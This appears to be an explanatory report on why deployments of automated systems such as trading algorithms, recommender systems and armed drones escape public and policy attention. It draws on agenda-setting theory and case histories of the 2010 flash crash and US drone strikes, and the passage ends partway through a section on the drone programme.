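# Why rapid deployments of autonomous systems escape public and policy attention

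## How issues gain public and policy attention

Automated and autonomous systems are machines and programs that work with little or no step-by-step direction from people. Some came into use on a very large scale before the public or lawmakers debated them. Computer programs were already placing a large share of the orders on American stock markets when a sudden crash in May 2010 drew public attention to them. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos each user of a social network sees, reached billions of people. American drones struck targets in Pakistan for years before officials in Washington would openly discuss the campaign. Ground robots now carry supplies to Ukrainian soldiers at the front. Secrecy can't fully explain the lack of attention, since anyone with a phone could watch a recommender system at work. Scale can't fully explain which systems get attention either,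 because robotaxis and police robots drew wide attention while there were still very few of them.

Political scientists have studied for more than fifty years why some issues get onto the agenda, the short list of subjects that the public or a government is actively considering, while others of similar importance stay off it. They built their theories mostly on issues like crime, oil spills, nuclear power and company takeovers, so how well the theories fit software and robots needs checking case by case.

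### Automated, remotely operated and autonomous systems

Deployment means putting a system into regular use, as opposed to building or testing it. Deployed systems differ in how much of the work they leave to people. An automated system does a task by itself, often by following fixed rules, as when a program splits a large share order into small ones and sends them out on a schedule. Most military drones and ground robots are remotely operated, meaning that a person steers them from a distance. An autonomous system carries out a task without a person directing each step, so its next action depends on what it encounters.

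One machine can combine all of these. A drone may hold its height and fly between two points unaided while a crew on another continent decides where to look and whether to fire. The drones used in strikes and the Ukrainian ground robots are therefore only partly autonomous. They still belong in a comparison of how machines spread without debate, because remotely operated machines can spread this way as easily as any others, but they provide only limited evidence about autonomy in particular.

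### Awareness, approval and salience

Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds relative to other issues. It differs from awareness, which is knowing about the issue, and from approval, which is liking it. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), defines political salience in nearly the same way, as an issue's importance to the average voter relative to other political issues. This relative importance matters most for politics, because someone may know that software picks the videos on their phone, dislike it, and tell a pollster so, yet never let it affect their vote.

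Britain's membership of the European Union shows how much an issue's salience can change. In March 2014, British adults were well aware of the EU, but only 13% put it among their top three concerns for the next general election. Within a few years it was the defining issue in British politics. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, use the episode to argue that salience comes from parties, campaigners and the press, who can create it quickly, and is not inherent in a subject.

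### How researchers measure attention

The standard measure of public attention is a survey question. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. In its *Most Important Problem* table for autumn 2026, 26% named the government or poor leadership, 17% named inflation, and 1% named the advance of computers and technology.

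It would be a mistake to read that 1% as a measure of indifference. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, points out that the question mixes two things, how much an issue matters to people and how badly they think it is going. In the simplest version of the model, an issue's score for one person is

b × |S − Q|

where b is the weight the issue carries in that person's political judgments, S is what the person wants and Q is what the person is getting. The most important problem is whichever issue has the highest product. So an issue can matter a great deal and score nothing, because all is well. Its ranking can also change when nothing about the issue has changed, because a war has ended or a recession has begun and people's worries have moved. In Gallup's answers from 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that mentions of the economy rose as leading economic indicators weakened,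 and mentions of foreign affairs rose with Americans' dislike of Russia.

Rewording the "most important problem" survey question either makes little difference or changes what is being asked. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found that answers about the most important "issue" were strikingly similar to answers about the most important "problem". In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) found that a new version of the question drew out more concern about global warming and the environment, which few people name in answer to the usual one. The usual question is good at showing when an issue has gained wide public attention, but for issues that haven't, it doesn't distinguish widespread background worry from no worry at all.

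Researchers measure press attention by counting articles. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) counted *New York Times* stories per quarter from 1995 to August 2020 that had terms such as "Ebola", "SARS" or "COVID-19" in the headline or opening paragraphs. They ran the same search on the Congressional Record, the transcript of what members say on the floor of the United States Congress. The method suits diseases because they have standard names. A new technology may have several names or none for its first few years, so a low count can mean either that journalists ignored it or that the researcher searched for the wrong term.

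Legislatures leave other traces of attention, such as hearings, bills, laws and budgets, and some are harder to produce than others. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call this difficulty "institutional friction" and find that it explains most of the differences in how closely each kind of output follows the public's priorities. A committee can call a hearing in weeks, while a law needs majorities and often years, so a hearing is an earlier sign of attention and takes less effort.

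Occasionally the measures all move together. In the late 1960s, American newspapers ran more crime stories, more Americans named crime as the most important problem, and Congress held more hearings on it, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures stopped moving together. Baumgartner and colleagues do not single out one as the main cause, because each reinforced the others.

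### Why most issues stay quiet, and what ends the quiet

The crime episode illustrates punctuated equilibrium, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's 1993 theory that policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes abruptly. They start from the fact that a government, like a person, can give full attention to only a few things at a time. Everything else goes to small communities of specialists, where officials, legislators on the relevant committee and interested firms settle thousands of matters in parallel, with little public attention. Baumgartner and Jones call such a community a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the monopoly as controlling both how people define the issue and who gets access to the institutions that decide it.

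The monopoly depends on a favourable public image. American civilian nuclear power had such an image while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. When opponents got people to associate it with danger and environmental damage instead, outsiders felt entitled to intervene, and the monopoly began to collapse. The resulting change tends to be large because newcomers usually want change, and more of them join as the conflict grows.

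There is quantitative support for this theory. Baumgartner and colleagues examined the yearly percentage changes in sixty categories of the United States federal budget from 1947 to 2003. If governments adjusted smoothly to circumstances, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve. Compared with that curve, the budget had far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones. The pattern fits the theory, though budget figures alone can't show that attention caused the jumps. If the theory is right, long periods of little attention to a new technology are normal, and no conspiracy is needed to explain them. Why these periods last so much longer in some cases than in others still needs explaining.

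Rapid deployments may escape attention partly because of the kind of trouble they cause. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as a crash or a leak, that puts an issue on the public agenda. The term comes from John Kingdon. In 1997 Thomas Birkland defined it more precisely as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or points to future harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events, which is useful because the theory would be true by definition if the term covered only events that had succeeded in focusing attention.

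DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, note that single events tend not to lead to new policy, and that school shootings repeatedly reach the American agenda but seldom change the law. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, however, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. When DeLeo and colleagues tested COVID-19 against the classic definition of a focusing event, it did not qualify, because experts had expected a pandemic, it struck everywhere, and it unfolded over months. It still had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the press. Slow and scattered harms have to reach the agenda through statistics that accumulate until somebody notices. Birkland's definition fits a stock market that plunges within minutes much better than a recommender system that slowly changes what people read.

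How long attention lasts is a separate matter, and the best-known account of it is a gloomy one. The economist Anthony Downs, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), described an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

1. A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than later.
2. Some dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that a solution is near.
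3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes in part from arrangements that benefit many of them.
4. Interest fades through discouragement, unease or boredom, and some newer issue takes its place.
5. The issue settles into a twilight of occasional revivals.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the issue-attention cycle. The likely ones harm a minority (usually under 15% of the population), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Social media feeds seem to fit that description fairly well.

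The second stage of the cycle can have lasting effects. Agencies and programmes that governments create at the height of public interest almost always survive its decline, as the Office of Economic Opportunity outlived the American "War on Poverty". DeLeo and colleagues go further than Downs and argue that a focusing event can bring lasting change in institutions and attitudes. Aviation security after September 11, 2001 is one of their examples. On either view, a fall in press coverage is poor evidence that an episode had no lasting effect, and judging that requires looking at which rules and offices remain.

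Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for rule-making on issues that few voters follow, where organised business tends to prevail. He compared the law on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan and found that managers of large firms got the rules they preferred in all four countries, often against substantial political opposition. Managers had lobbyists, seats on the committees that drafted the codes, and the deference of legislators and reporters who knew less about the subject. These advantages shrink as voters begin to care, which can happen abruptly after a scandal.

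Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that the public's attention is finite, so voters can discipline policy on only a few issues at once, and that weaker groups get an issue onto that short list through press coverage. Morgan and Ibsen expect technical subjects to escape public attention more often than others. They also report a case that fits the theory poorly, in which German banks won looser European rules on how much capital they must hold by publicly arguing that strict rules would cut off credit to small firms. So public attention weakens business on average, but much depends on who frames the issue.

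Timing is a further difficulty, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, firms, users and whole routines depend on the technology as it is.

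History shows that new technologies can be controlled, although the Collingridge dilemma, taken literally, would make control impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews forty years of risk management and finds the dilemma real but often manageable. A new machine may do harm through an old, well-understood mechanism. People could predict what a new engine's exhaust would contain without understanding every detail of the engine, and car regulators started late but caught up. The article's harder cases include risks that depend on how people and societies respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse and loosely defined. Recommender systems and general-purpose AI look much more like these harder cases than like car exhaust. Collingridge's own advice was to keep options open, for instance by choosing many small units over a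 few huge ones, so that mistakes stay easy to correct.

The dilemma is about knowledge, but in Downs's first stage some experts already know about the harm and it still gets little attention. A society can therefore lose time while nobody understands the effects, and then lose more before the public or policymakers listen to those who do.

### Attention lag and the cost of delay

Attention lag is the time between a deployment reaching a stated scale and the first sustained public or legislative discussion of it. Measuring it requires choosing that scale and deciding what counts as sustained. Several months of coverage or a series of hearings should count, but a single newspaper feature should not. Different choices can change the result by years, so a reported lag means little unless it states how its start and end were defined.

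What a given lag costs depends on how fast the deployment is growing, and the usual measure of that is the doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. If the quantity goes from N₁ to N₂ over a period t, and grows at a steady percentage rate, the doubling time is

T = t · ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. During a delay of length L, the quantity then multiplies by

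2^(L/T)

In a hypothetical country, 1,000 delivery robots are at work in January and 8,000 are at work eighteen months later. The number has doubled three times, and the formula gives a doubling time of T = 18 × 0.693 / 2.079 = 6 months. If parliament holds its first serious debate two years after the number reaches 8,000, the lag is 24 months and the multiplier is 2^(24/6) = 16, so there are 128,000 robots by the time of the debate. With a doubling time of one year, the same lag would have meant a fourfold increase, to 32,000. With a doubling time of ten years, the number would have risen by about 15%, and few people would have lost much from the delay.

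Deployments rarely grow at a steady rate for long. Growth looks fast from a tiny base and slows as buyers run out, so applying an early doubling time to a long delay will overstate the growth. Doubling times allow a rough comparison between trades, air strikes, users and robots, but raw counts do not, because one air strike is not equivalent to one recommended video.

If a deployment has not yet received sustained discussion, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum for the lag. The lag can also be negative, as with robotaxis, where the argument began before the fleets were large.

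## Algorithmic trading in stock markets

Until the late 1990s, people handled most American share trades, on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange or as dealers quoting prices for Nasdaq stocks. Ten years later computers handled most of them, and few people outside finance had noticed. The change brought a risk of sudden crashes, like the one in May 2010. It also brought a gradual, widely spread cost that no crash would have revealed. Economists could measure this cost only after a regulator used its legal powers to get the data.

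### What trading algorithms do

A trading algorithm is a program that decides some or all of the details of an order, such as when to send it, to which market, at what price and for how many shares. Many of these programs trade on behalf of ordinary investors. A pension fund's broker, for instance, uses one to split up a large sale, because offering a million shares at once would push the price down.

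High-frequency trading firms use algorithms to trade with their own money. Their programs send and cancel orders within fractions of a second without a person approving each one, so they are closer to autonomous systems than the broker's program is.

The older way is market making. A firm simultaneously offers to buy a share at $50.00 and to sell it at $50.01. When one investor sells to the firm and another buys from it, the firm keeps the one-cent difference, called the spread, and neither investor has to wait for the other. In practice the firm keeps much less, because prices often move against it between the two trades. *Computerized and High-Frequency Trading* puts high-frequency traders' average net profit in American shares at around 0.1 cents a share. At that rate a firm has to trade a billion shares to earn $1 million.

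The other way is to race to trade at stale prices, which economists call latency arbitrage. Suppose good news lifts the price of a stock index future in Chicago. For a few thousandths of a second, market makers still have offers to sell shares at the old price on the main American exchanges, whose computers are in New Jersey. Whoever buys at that price makes an almost certain profit. The market makers rush to cancel their offers while other firms rush to buy. The exchange's computer processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the first to arrive succeeds even if every firm saw the news at the same instant.

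To trade faster than their rivals, firms have paid for microwave links between cities and for space beside the exchanges' computers, or even on the exchanges' roofs. Market makers who expect to lose some of these races protect themselves by quoting wider spreads, which raises costs for investors who aren't racing. Eric Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, and two colleagues have proposed that exchanges gather orders for a fraction of a second and process them together in an auction, so that arriving a millionth of a second earlier would no longer matter.

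### The rules that opened the way

American regulators did much to create this market. In 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation ATS, which let electronic trading systems match buyers with sellers under the lighter rules for brokers instead of registering as exchanges.

Regulation NMS followed in 2005. Its central provision, Rule 611, in effect forbids a market from executing an order at a worse price than another market is displaying. The rule protects a displayed price only if it is "immediately and automatically accessible", according to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). A price that somebody on a trading floor had to confirm by hand did not qualify, so the New York Stock Exchange had a strong reason to automate.

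Rule 611 also made it worthwhile to open new exchanges, because brokers in practice had to connect to every market that might display the best price. About eight exchanges traded these shares in 2005. *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (WilmerHale, 2026) counts 17 in June 2026, with three more approved. When the same share trades in many markets, a price change in one leaves prices in the others stale until they update. Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that fast traders have exploited these delays at the expense of regular investors.

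The SEC made these rules in public, and two of its five commissioners dissented from Regulation NMS. But few voters follow disputes about price protection between trading venues, so the issue was well suited to quiet politics.

Daily trading volume then grew from about 3 billion shares in 2003 to nearly 10 billion in 2009, doubling about every three and a half years, according to Angel, Harris and Spatt's *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (2010). The share from high-frequency firms is harder to establish. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) described their trading as "a dominant component of the current market structure", and estimates at the time typically put it at half of all volume or more. But the SEC publishes no yearly series, and the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) noted that the term has no precise legal or regulatory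 definition, so it is not clear what a regulator would count.

Consultancies have tried to fill the gap with estimates of high-frequency trading's share of the market. The Tabb Group put it at 61% in 2009 and 51% a few years later, according to WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself*, which also mentions an Australian newspaper's figure of 70% from the same week. Aite Group's estimates, in Markets Media's *Spotlight on HFT Dims*, fell from 60–65% in 2009 to 48–50%. The latest figure, roughly 50%, comes from Better Markets' *SEC Proposal Would Bring Much Needed Oversight and Transparency*, a statement on a rule that the SEC proposed in 2022. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* gives a range of 24% to 43% for Europe. Much of that range comes from the definition, since counting every order that behaves like high-frequency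 trading gives a higher share than counting only firms whose main business is high-frequency trading.

If these estimates are roughly right, high-frequency trading was already at or near its peak share when most people first heard of it. Trading algorithms of all kinds kept spreading. Gensler (2024), then the SEC's chair, said that markets "overwhelmingly trade electronically" and that volume in listed shares had tripled in 17 years.

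### From the financial press to the front page

Journalists and senators became more interested in algorithmic trading in the summer of 2009. That July the FBI arrested a former Goldman Sachs programmer whom it accused of copying the bank's trading code, and *The New York Times* ran a front-page article on traders who profited by trading within milliseconds. On 28 October, according to WatersTechnology's *High-Frequency Trading Special Report*, an SEC official told a Senate subcommittee that faster access could help such traders set off sharp price moves and profit from them. In January 2010 the SEC voted 5–0 to ask for public comment on the subject.

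The attention lag was short, probably a year or two, if measured from when algorithmic trading reached half of American share volume, but about eleven years if measured from Regulation ATS. By then, discussion was still mostly confined to regulators, a few senators and the financial press.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 carried it much further. The staffs of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on it that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote its account of the sequence, on a day when prices were already unusually volatile:

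1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect shares it already owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of whatever volume had traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.
2. High-frequency traders and others bought at first. Later the fast traders mostly passed contracts back and forth among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while buying only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
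3. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the futures price had dropped 5.1% in 13 minutes. Waiting orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.
4. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied, and over the next 23 minutes the future rose 6.4%.
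5. Individual shares were still falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled them.

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a major American share index, fell nearly 1,000 points during the crash before recovering to end the day down 348.

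The fund's algorithm sold faster as trading volume rose, but volume was a poor guide because fast traders were reselling contracts to each other, which raised volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. A price limit would have slowed its selling. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded from the trading records that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts on offer at each price just before the price moved. In 2015 the American government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, for placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Researchers who examined the entire order book found it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash.

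The crash was a clear focusing event, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it the same month (U.S. Senate, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, 2010). In a June survey cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, over 80% of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributor to the day's volatility. Public debate thus focused on high-frequency traders, although an ordinary fund company's program had started the selling.

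Two later events kept the subject in the news. The first was on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a large American broker, installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. That server still held a disused function, which the day's orders switched on, and it kept sending out orders after customers' requests had been filled. Knight lost about $440 million in 45 minutes and needed a rescue. In a paper Knight had commissioned, Angel, Harris and Spatt had warned of brokers with too few real-time controls on electronic trading and supported an SEC proposal to require them. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010 and later fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. The second event was a Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2012 on the rules for computerised trading.

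In March 2014, Michael Lewis, who called the stock market "rigged", published *Flash Boys*, a bestseller about traders who discovered that faster firms were getting ahead of their orders and who set up an exchange to stop it. By June, the Congressional Research Service was reporting increased concern, several investigations, and bills in Congress. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, had also announced plans that included requiring unregistered high-frequency trading firms to register.

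Attention declined after that. Markets Media ran a headline about the dimming spotlight and reported that nobody expected the SEC to try to ban high-frequency trading. Congress passed no law to restrict it but ordered a staff report on algorithmic trading in 2018. The SEC did not adopt a rule to register more high-frequency trading firms as dealers until 2024, and a federal court in Texas struck the rule down the same year.

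### A cost of pence per trade

The crash lasted 36 minutes, but the races to trade at stale prices, known as latency arbitrage, went on every day. For years, critics and defenders of the practice argued about it without much evidence. The head of an industry lobby said in 2016 that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth."

Researchers could not settle the argument with ordinary market data, which record only the orders that had some effect. When several firms tried to buy at a stale price, researchers could see the successful purchase but not the attempts that arrived too late.

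*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used data that included traders' failed attempts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of the 350 largest listed British companies. There were about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The economists counted a race whenever at least two participants went after the same share at the same price, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing, before any participant could have reacted to the first message. That window averaged about 200 millionths of a second.

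Shares in each of the hundred largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms won 82% of the races. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and the average prize was about £2.

To turn this into a cost for investors, Aquilina and colleagues divided the total prize money by the value of all trading. The result was 0.42 basis points, where a basis point is one hundredth of 1%. Dividing only by the trading that took place outside races gives 0.53 basis points, which is the better figure for an ordinary investor, who never enters a race. On a £10,000 purchase of shares the cost is

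£10,000 × 0.53 / 10,000 = £0.53

On the same purchase, the spread costs the investor a little over £3 in total, or just over 3 basis points. Without the races, that cost would be about 17% lower.

A loss of 53 pence per £10,000 traded is too small to prompt complaints to members of parliament, and brokers' statements don't list it. But a fund that trades £10 billion of shares a year loses about £530,000, and the estimated loss across share markets worldwide is about $5 billion a year.

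These figures depend a good deal on what counts as a race. The cost on the £10,000 purchase drops to 22 pence with a window of 50 millionths of a second and rises to £1.31 with a window of three thousandths of a second. The worldwide total ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. It is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange and leaves out futures, currencies and bonds. Aquilina and colleagues see some truth in both "myth" and "rigged". In their view, households need not worry about their retirement savings, but large investors pay noticeably more, and a few firms earn enough to have a strong interest in keeping the market as it is.

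Few outsiders could have done this study, because regulators control access to such data and can withdraw it. After Kirilenko and colleagues released their first results on the flash crash, the CFTC ended academic access to the relevant data, so the researchers could no longer directly estimate how much fast traders cost slower market makers.

Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move to electronic markets clearly lowered the cost of trading, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Algorithms were not the only cause. In 2001 American exchanges began to price shares in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which by itself allowed the narrowest possible spread to fall from 6.25 cents to one cent.

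Better evidence of causation comes from 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange began updating its quotes automatically for some shares before others, making algorithmic trading easier in the first group. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) compared the groups and found that the change narrowed spreads on large companies' shares. Jones (2013), in *What do we know about high-frequency trading?*, reviewed several such changes and found that liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, improved almost every time a change brought in more high-frequency trading. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) reaches largely the same conclusion about normal conditions, but adds that some types of algorithmic trading may make periods of stress worse.

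These findings are compatible with the London study. Investors probably paid less to trade in 2015 than in 1995, but still more than was necessary with the technology available.

### What regulators did, and how long it took

Regulators acted fastest on safeguards against another crash. In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers that pause trading in a single share after a sharp move, and the rule on brokers' risk controls followed within months. Regulators had more difficulty with rules that would have let them see more of what algorithms were doing.

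In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have required more trading firms to register, test their algorithms and limit the orders those algorithms could send. Firms would also have had to keep their source code where officials could inspect it without a subpoena. They objected most strongly to that provision, because the code is their main trade secret. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in June 2020. Since then it has relied on a short set of principles that leave exchanges to write their own rules against disruption by electronic trading.

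The European Union went further with MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, which took effect in January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must notify its regulator, flag each order that an algorithm generates, and identify the algorithm responsible. Investigators can then trace a burst of strange orders to one program. Firms must still flag these orders in 2026, but the flags go to exchanges and supervisors, so they do little to make the public aware of the algorithms.

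In June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 611, one of the rules that shaped the electronic market in the United States. It argued that the rule has multiplied exchanges and that modern markets no longer need it. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, was one of the two commissioners who dissented when the rule was adopted in 2005. Citadel Securities, one of the largest electronic trading firms, opposes the repeal and has warned that it could hurt retail investors, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*. The SEC has set no date for a final vote.

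The most ambitious American response to the flash crash was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks every order in American shares and options from start to finish. Regulators took nearly five months to explain the crash, partly because no single record covered all the markets. The SEC proposed the database in May 2010 and adopted Rule 613, which required it, in July 2012, but left the exchanges to design, build and run it together. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016. The exchanges missed their first deadline a year later and replaced the main contractor in 2019. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash.

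The exchanges and brokers have argued about the cost of the audit trail ever since. Citadel Securities and a trade group sued over the funding plan, and a federal court invalidated it in July 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reported. The SEC approved a new fee model in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves New Fee Model for Stock Trade Audit Trail* (2026), and opened a review of the whole system in April.

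In November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and take over the Consolidated Audit Trail database from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data, and Congress would fund the database, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027. The securities industry's main trade body supports the plan, as Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) shows. The plan would relieve the industry of the cost but make the database's budget depend on Congress staying interested in a subject that has drawn little public attention since *Flash Boys*.

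## United States drone strikes outside declared war zones

The armed drones that the United States uses against militants are remotely piloted. A crew on the ground, often at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, flies the aircraft, watches its cameras and fires its missiles. The strikes show how a government can kill people with a new kind of machine for years with little debate at home. Unlike trading algorithms, which spread under published rules that few people read, the drone programme was an official secret.

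Most U.S. drone strikes outside declared war zones hit Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Presidents relied on a law that Congress passed within days of the September 11, 2001 attacks. The law allows force against those responsible for the attacks, and later administrations applied it to groups such as al-Shabaab in Somalia. Expanding the campaign to another country did not require a new vote, so Congress had no set occasion to debate it.

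### From one strike to hundreds

In November 2002, a CIA drone strike on a car in Yemen killed six men, including an American citizen. Strikes in Pakistan began in 2004 and stayed rare for several years. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, counted 5 there in 2007 and 128 in 2010, so the yearly number doubled about every eight months.

During Barack Obama's presidency, drone strikes shifted from Pakistan towards Yemen. Alfano, Clarr and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Drones*, use the Bureau's records to count 307 strikes in Pakistan in his first term and 68 in his second, while Yemen's total rose from 83 to 132. In Donald Trump's first term, the totals were 6 in Pakistan and 34 in Yemen.

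The growth occurred partly because drones had become available. McKelvey (2013) reports in *Media Coverage of the Drone Program* that the American army had 54 drones in October 2001 and more than 4,000 about a decade later, though most of those were small and unarmed. Arming drones also cut the time between identifying an enemy and attacking from as much as three days to about five minutes.

### An open secret

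The CIA ran the strikes in Pakistan as a covert operation, so officials were not supposed to discuss them, but they did when it suited them. After a drone killed the Pakistani Taliban leader Baitullah Mehsud in 2009, officials gave reporters graphic details off the record. They would not talk about most other strikes or say who could be a target. CIA officials argued that insurgent leaders who learned how the agency weighed civilian deaths could protect themselves by staying among civilians.

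Reporters had few ways to check what they heard. Pakistan's army barred Western journalists from the tribal areas unless soldiers escorted them, and some local reporters who visited the strike sites died. The US Air Force had let journalists interview drone crews at Creech, but it closed the base to them after a 2009 *Washington Post* article about the drones' video feeds. McKelvey found that requests to visit were still unsuccessful more than three years later.

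In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that the strikes had not caused "a single collateral death" for nearly a year. The CIA had carried out dozens of strikes in that time. Several large news organisations reported the claim with little scepticism, and an editor at Reuters later told the journalist Tara McKelvey that Reuters had not checked it. That August Scott Shane of *The New York Times* checked the claim and compared it with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's finding that at least 45 civilians had died in ten strikes.

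### What the newspapers printed

McKelvey searched four newspapers and *Time* magazine for articles containing both "drone" and "strike". The Bureau's counts for Pakistan give a rough comparison, although the articles cover other countries too.

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes in Pakistan | 54 | 128 | 75 | 50 |
| Articles in five US publications | 326 | 435 | 577 | 625 (to November) |

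The press did cover drones. In 2009 the five publications together ran six or seven articles a week that mentioned them, some probably only in passing. Coverage kept growing after the strikes in Pakistan peaked, which suggests that something other than the number of strikes was driving the growth.

Coverage in McKelvey's chart rose around particular events. It reached 87 articles in May 2011, when American commandos killed Osama bin Laden, and peaked at 96 that October, after a drone in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a radical cleric and American citizen whom no court had convicted. The next high point was 88 in May 2012. Brennan had just used the word "drone" openly in a speech and said that the strikes raised "profound moral questions". At the end of that month, *Newsweek* and *The New York Times* described how Obama approved names for a "kill list".

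Awlaki's death looks like a focusing event, though an odd one, because American drones had already killed well over a thousand people. The killing was new to American readers because Awlaki was a US citizen, and an editor at Reuters called it a watershed for that reason.

Articles on whether the strikes were legal followed the same pattern. McKelvey's yearly totals for these articles are unreliable because several from early 2010 are listed under the following year. Sorted by date, the list has 17 articles from four newspapers in the year to June 2010, 15 in the next year and 51 in the year after. Newspapers therefore reported often on strikes during the busiest period of the campaign in Pakistan but published very little about their legality.

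The length of the attention lag depends on what kind of coverage counts. Strikes in Pakistan passed 50 a year in 2009, and if routine news reports count, there was almost no lag. Sustained argument about the programme began about two years later, in autumn 2011. In Congress, a House subcommittee held two hearings on drones in the spring of 2010, but the Senate held no public hearing on targeted killing until 2013.

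Routine news reports often left out civilian deaths. The political scientist Jeffrey Bachman, writing in The Conversation, compared 81 *New York Times* stories and 26 *Washington Post* stories from 2009 to 2014 with the Bureau's records. Each story appeared within two days of a particular strike in Pakistan or Yemen. According to the Bureau, 33 of the strikes killed civilians, between 180 and 302 in all. The newspapers reported civilian deaths in three of those strikes, with nine deaths in total.

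The comparison is a little unfair to the newspapers, because the Bureau had months to investigate and they had two days. But neither paper printed a correction when better evidence emerged, which is harder to defend. An assistant to the corrections editor at *The New York Times* told Bachman that the paper did not "re-report old stories", yet it had returned to earlier strikes at least 15 times to establish whether a prominent target had died.

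### How the Bureau's database became the press's evidence

The Bureau kept a file on every reported strike, drawing on local and international news, officials, court papers and its own researchers in the field. Where accounts conflicted, it gave deaths as a range and revised the range as evidence came in. Its range for civilian deaths in Pakistan from 2009 to 2020 was 257 to 637.

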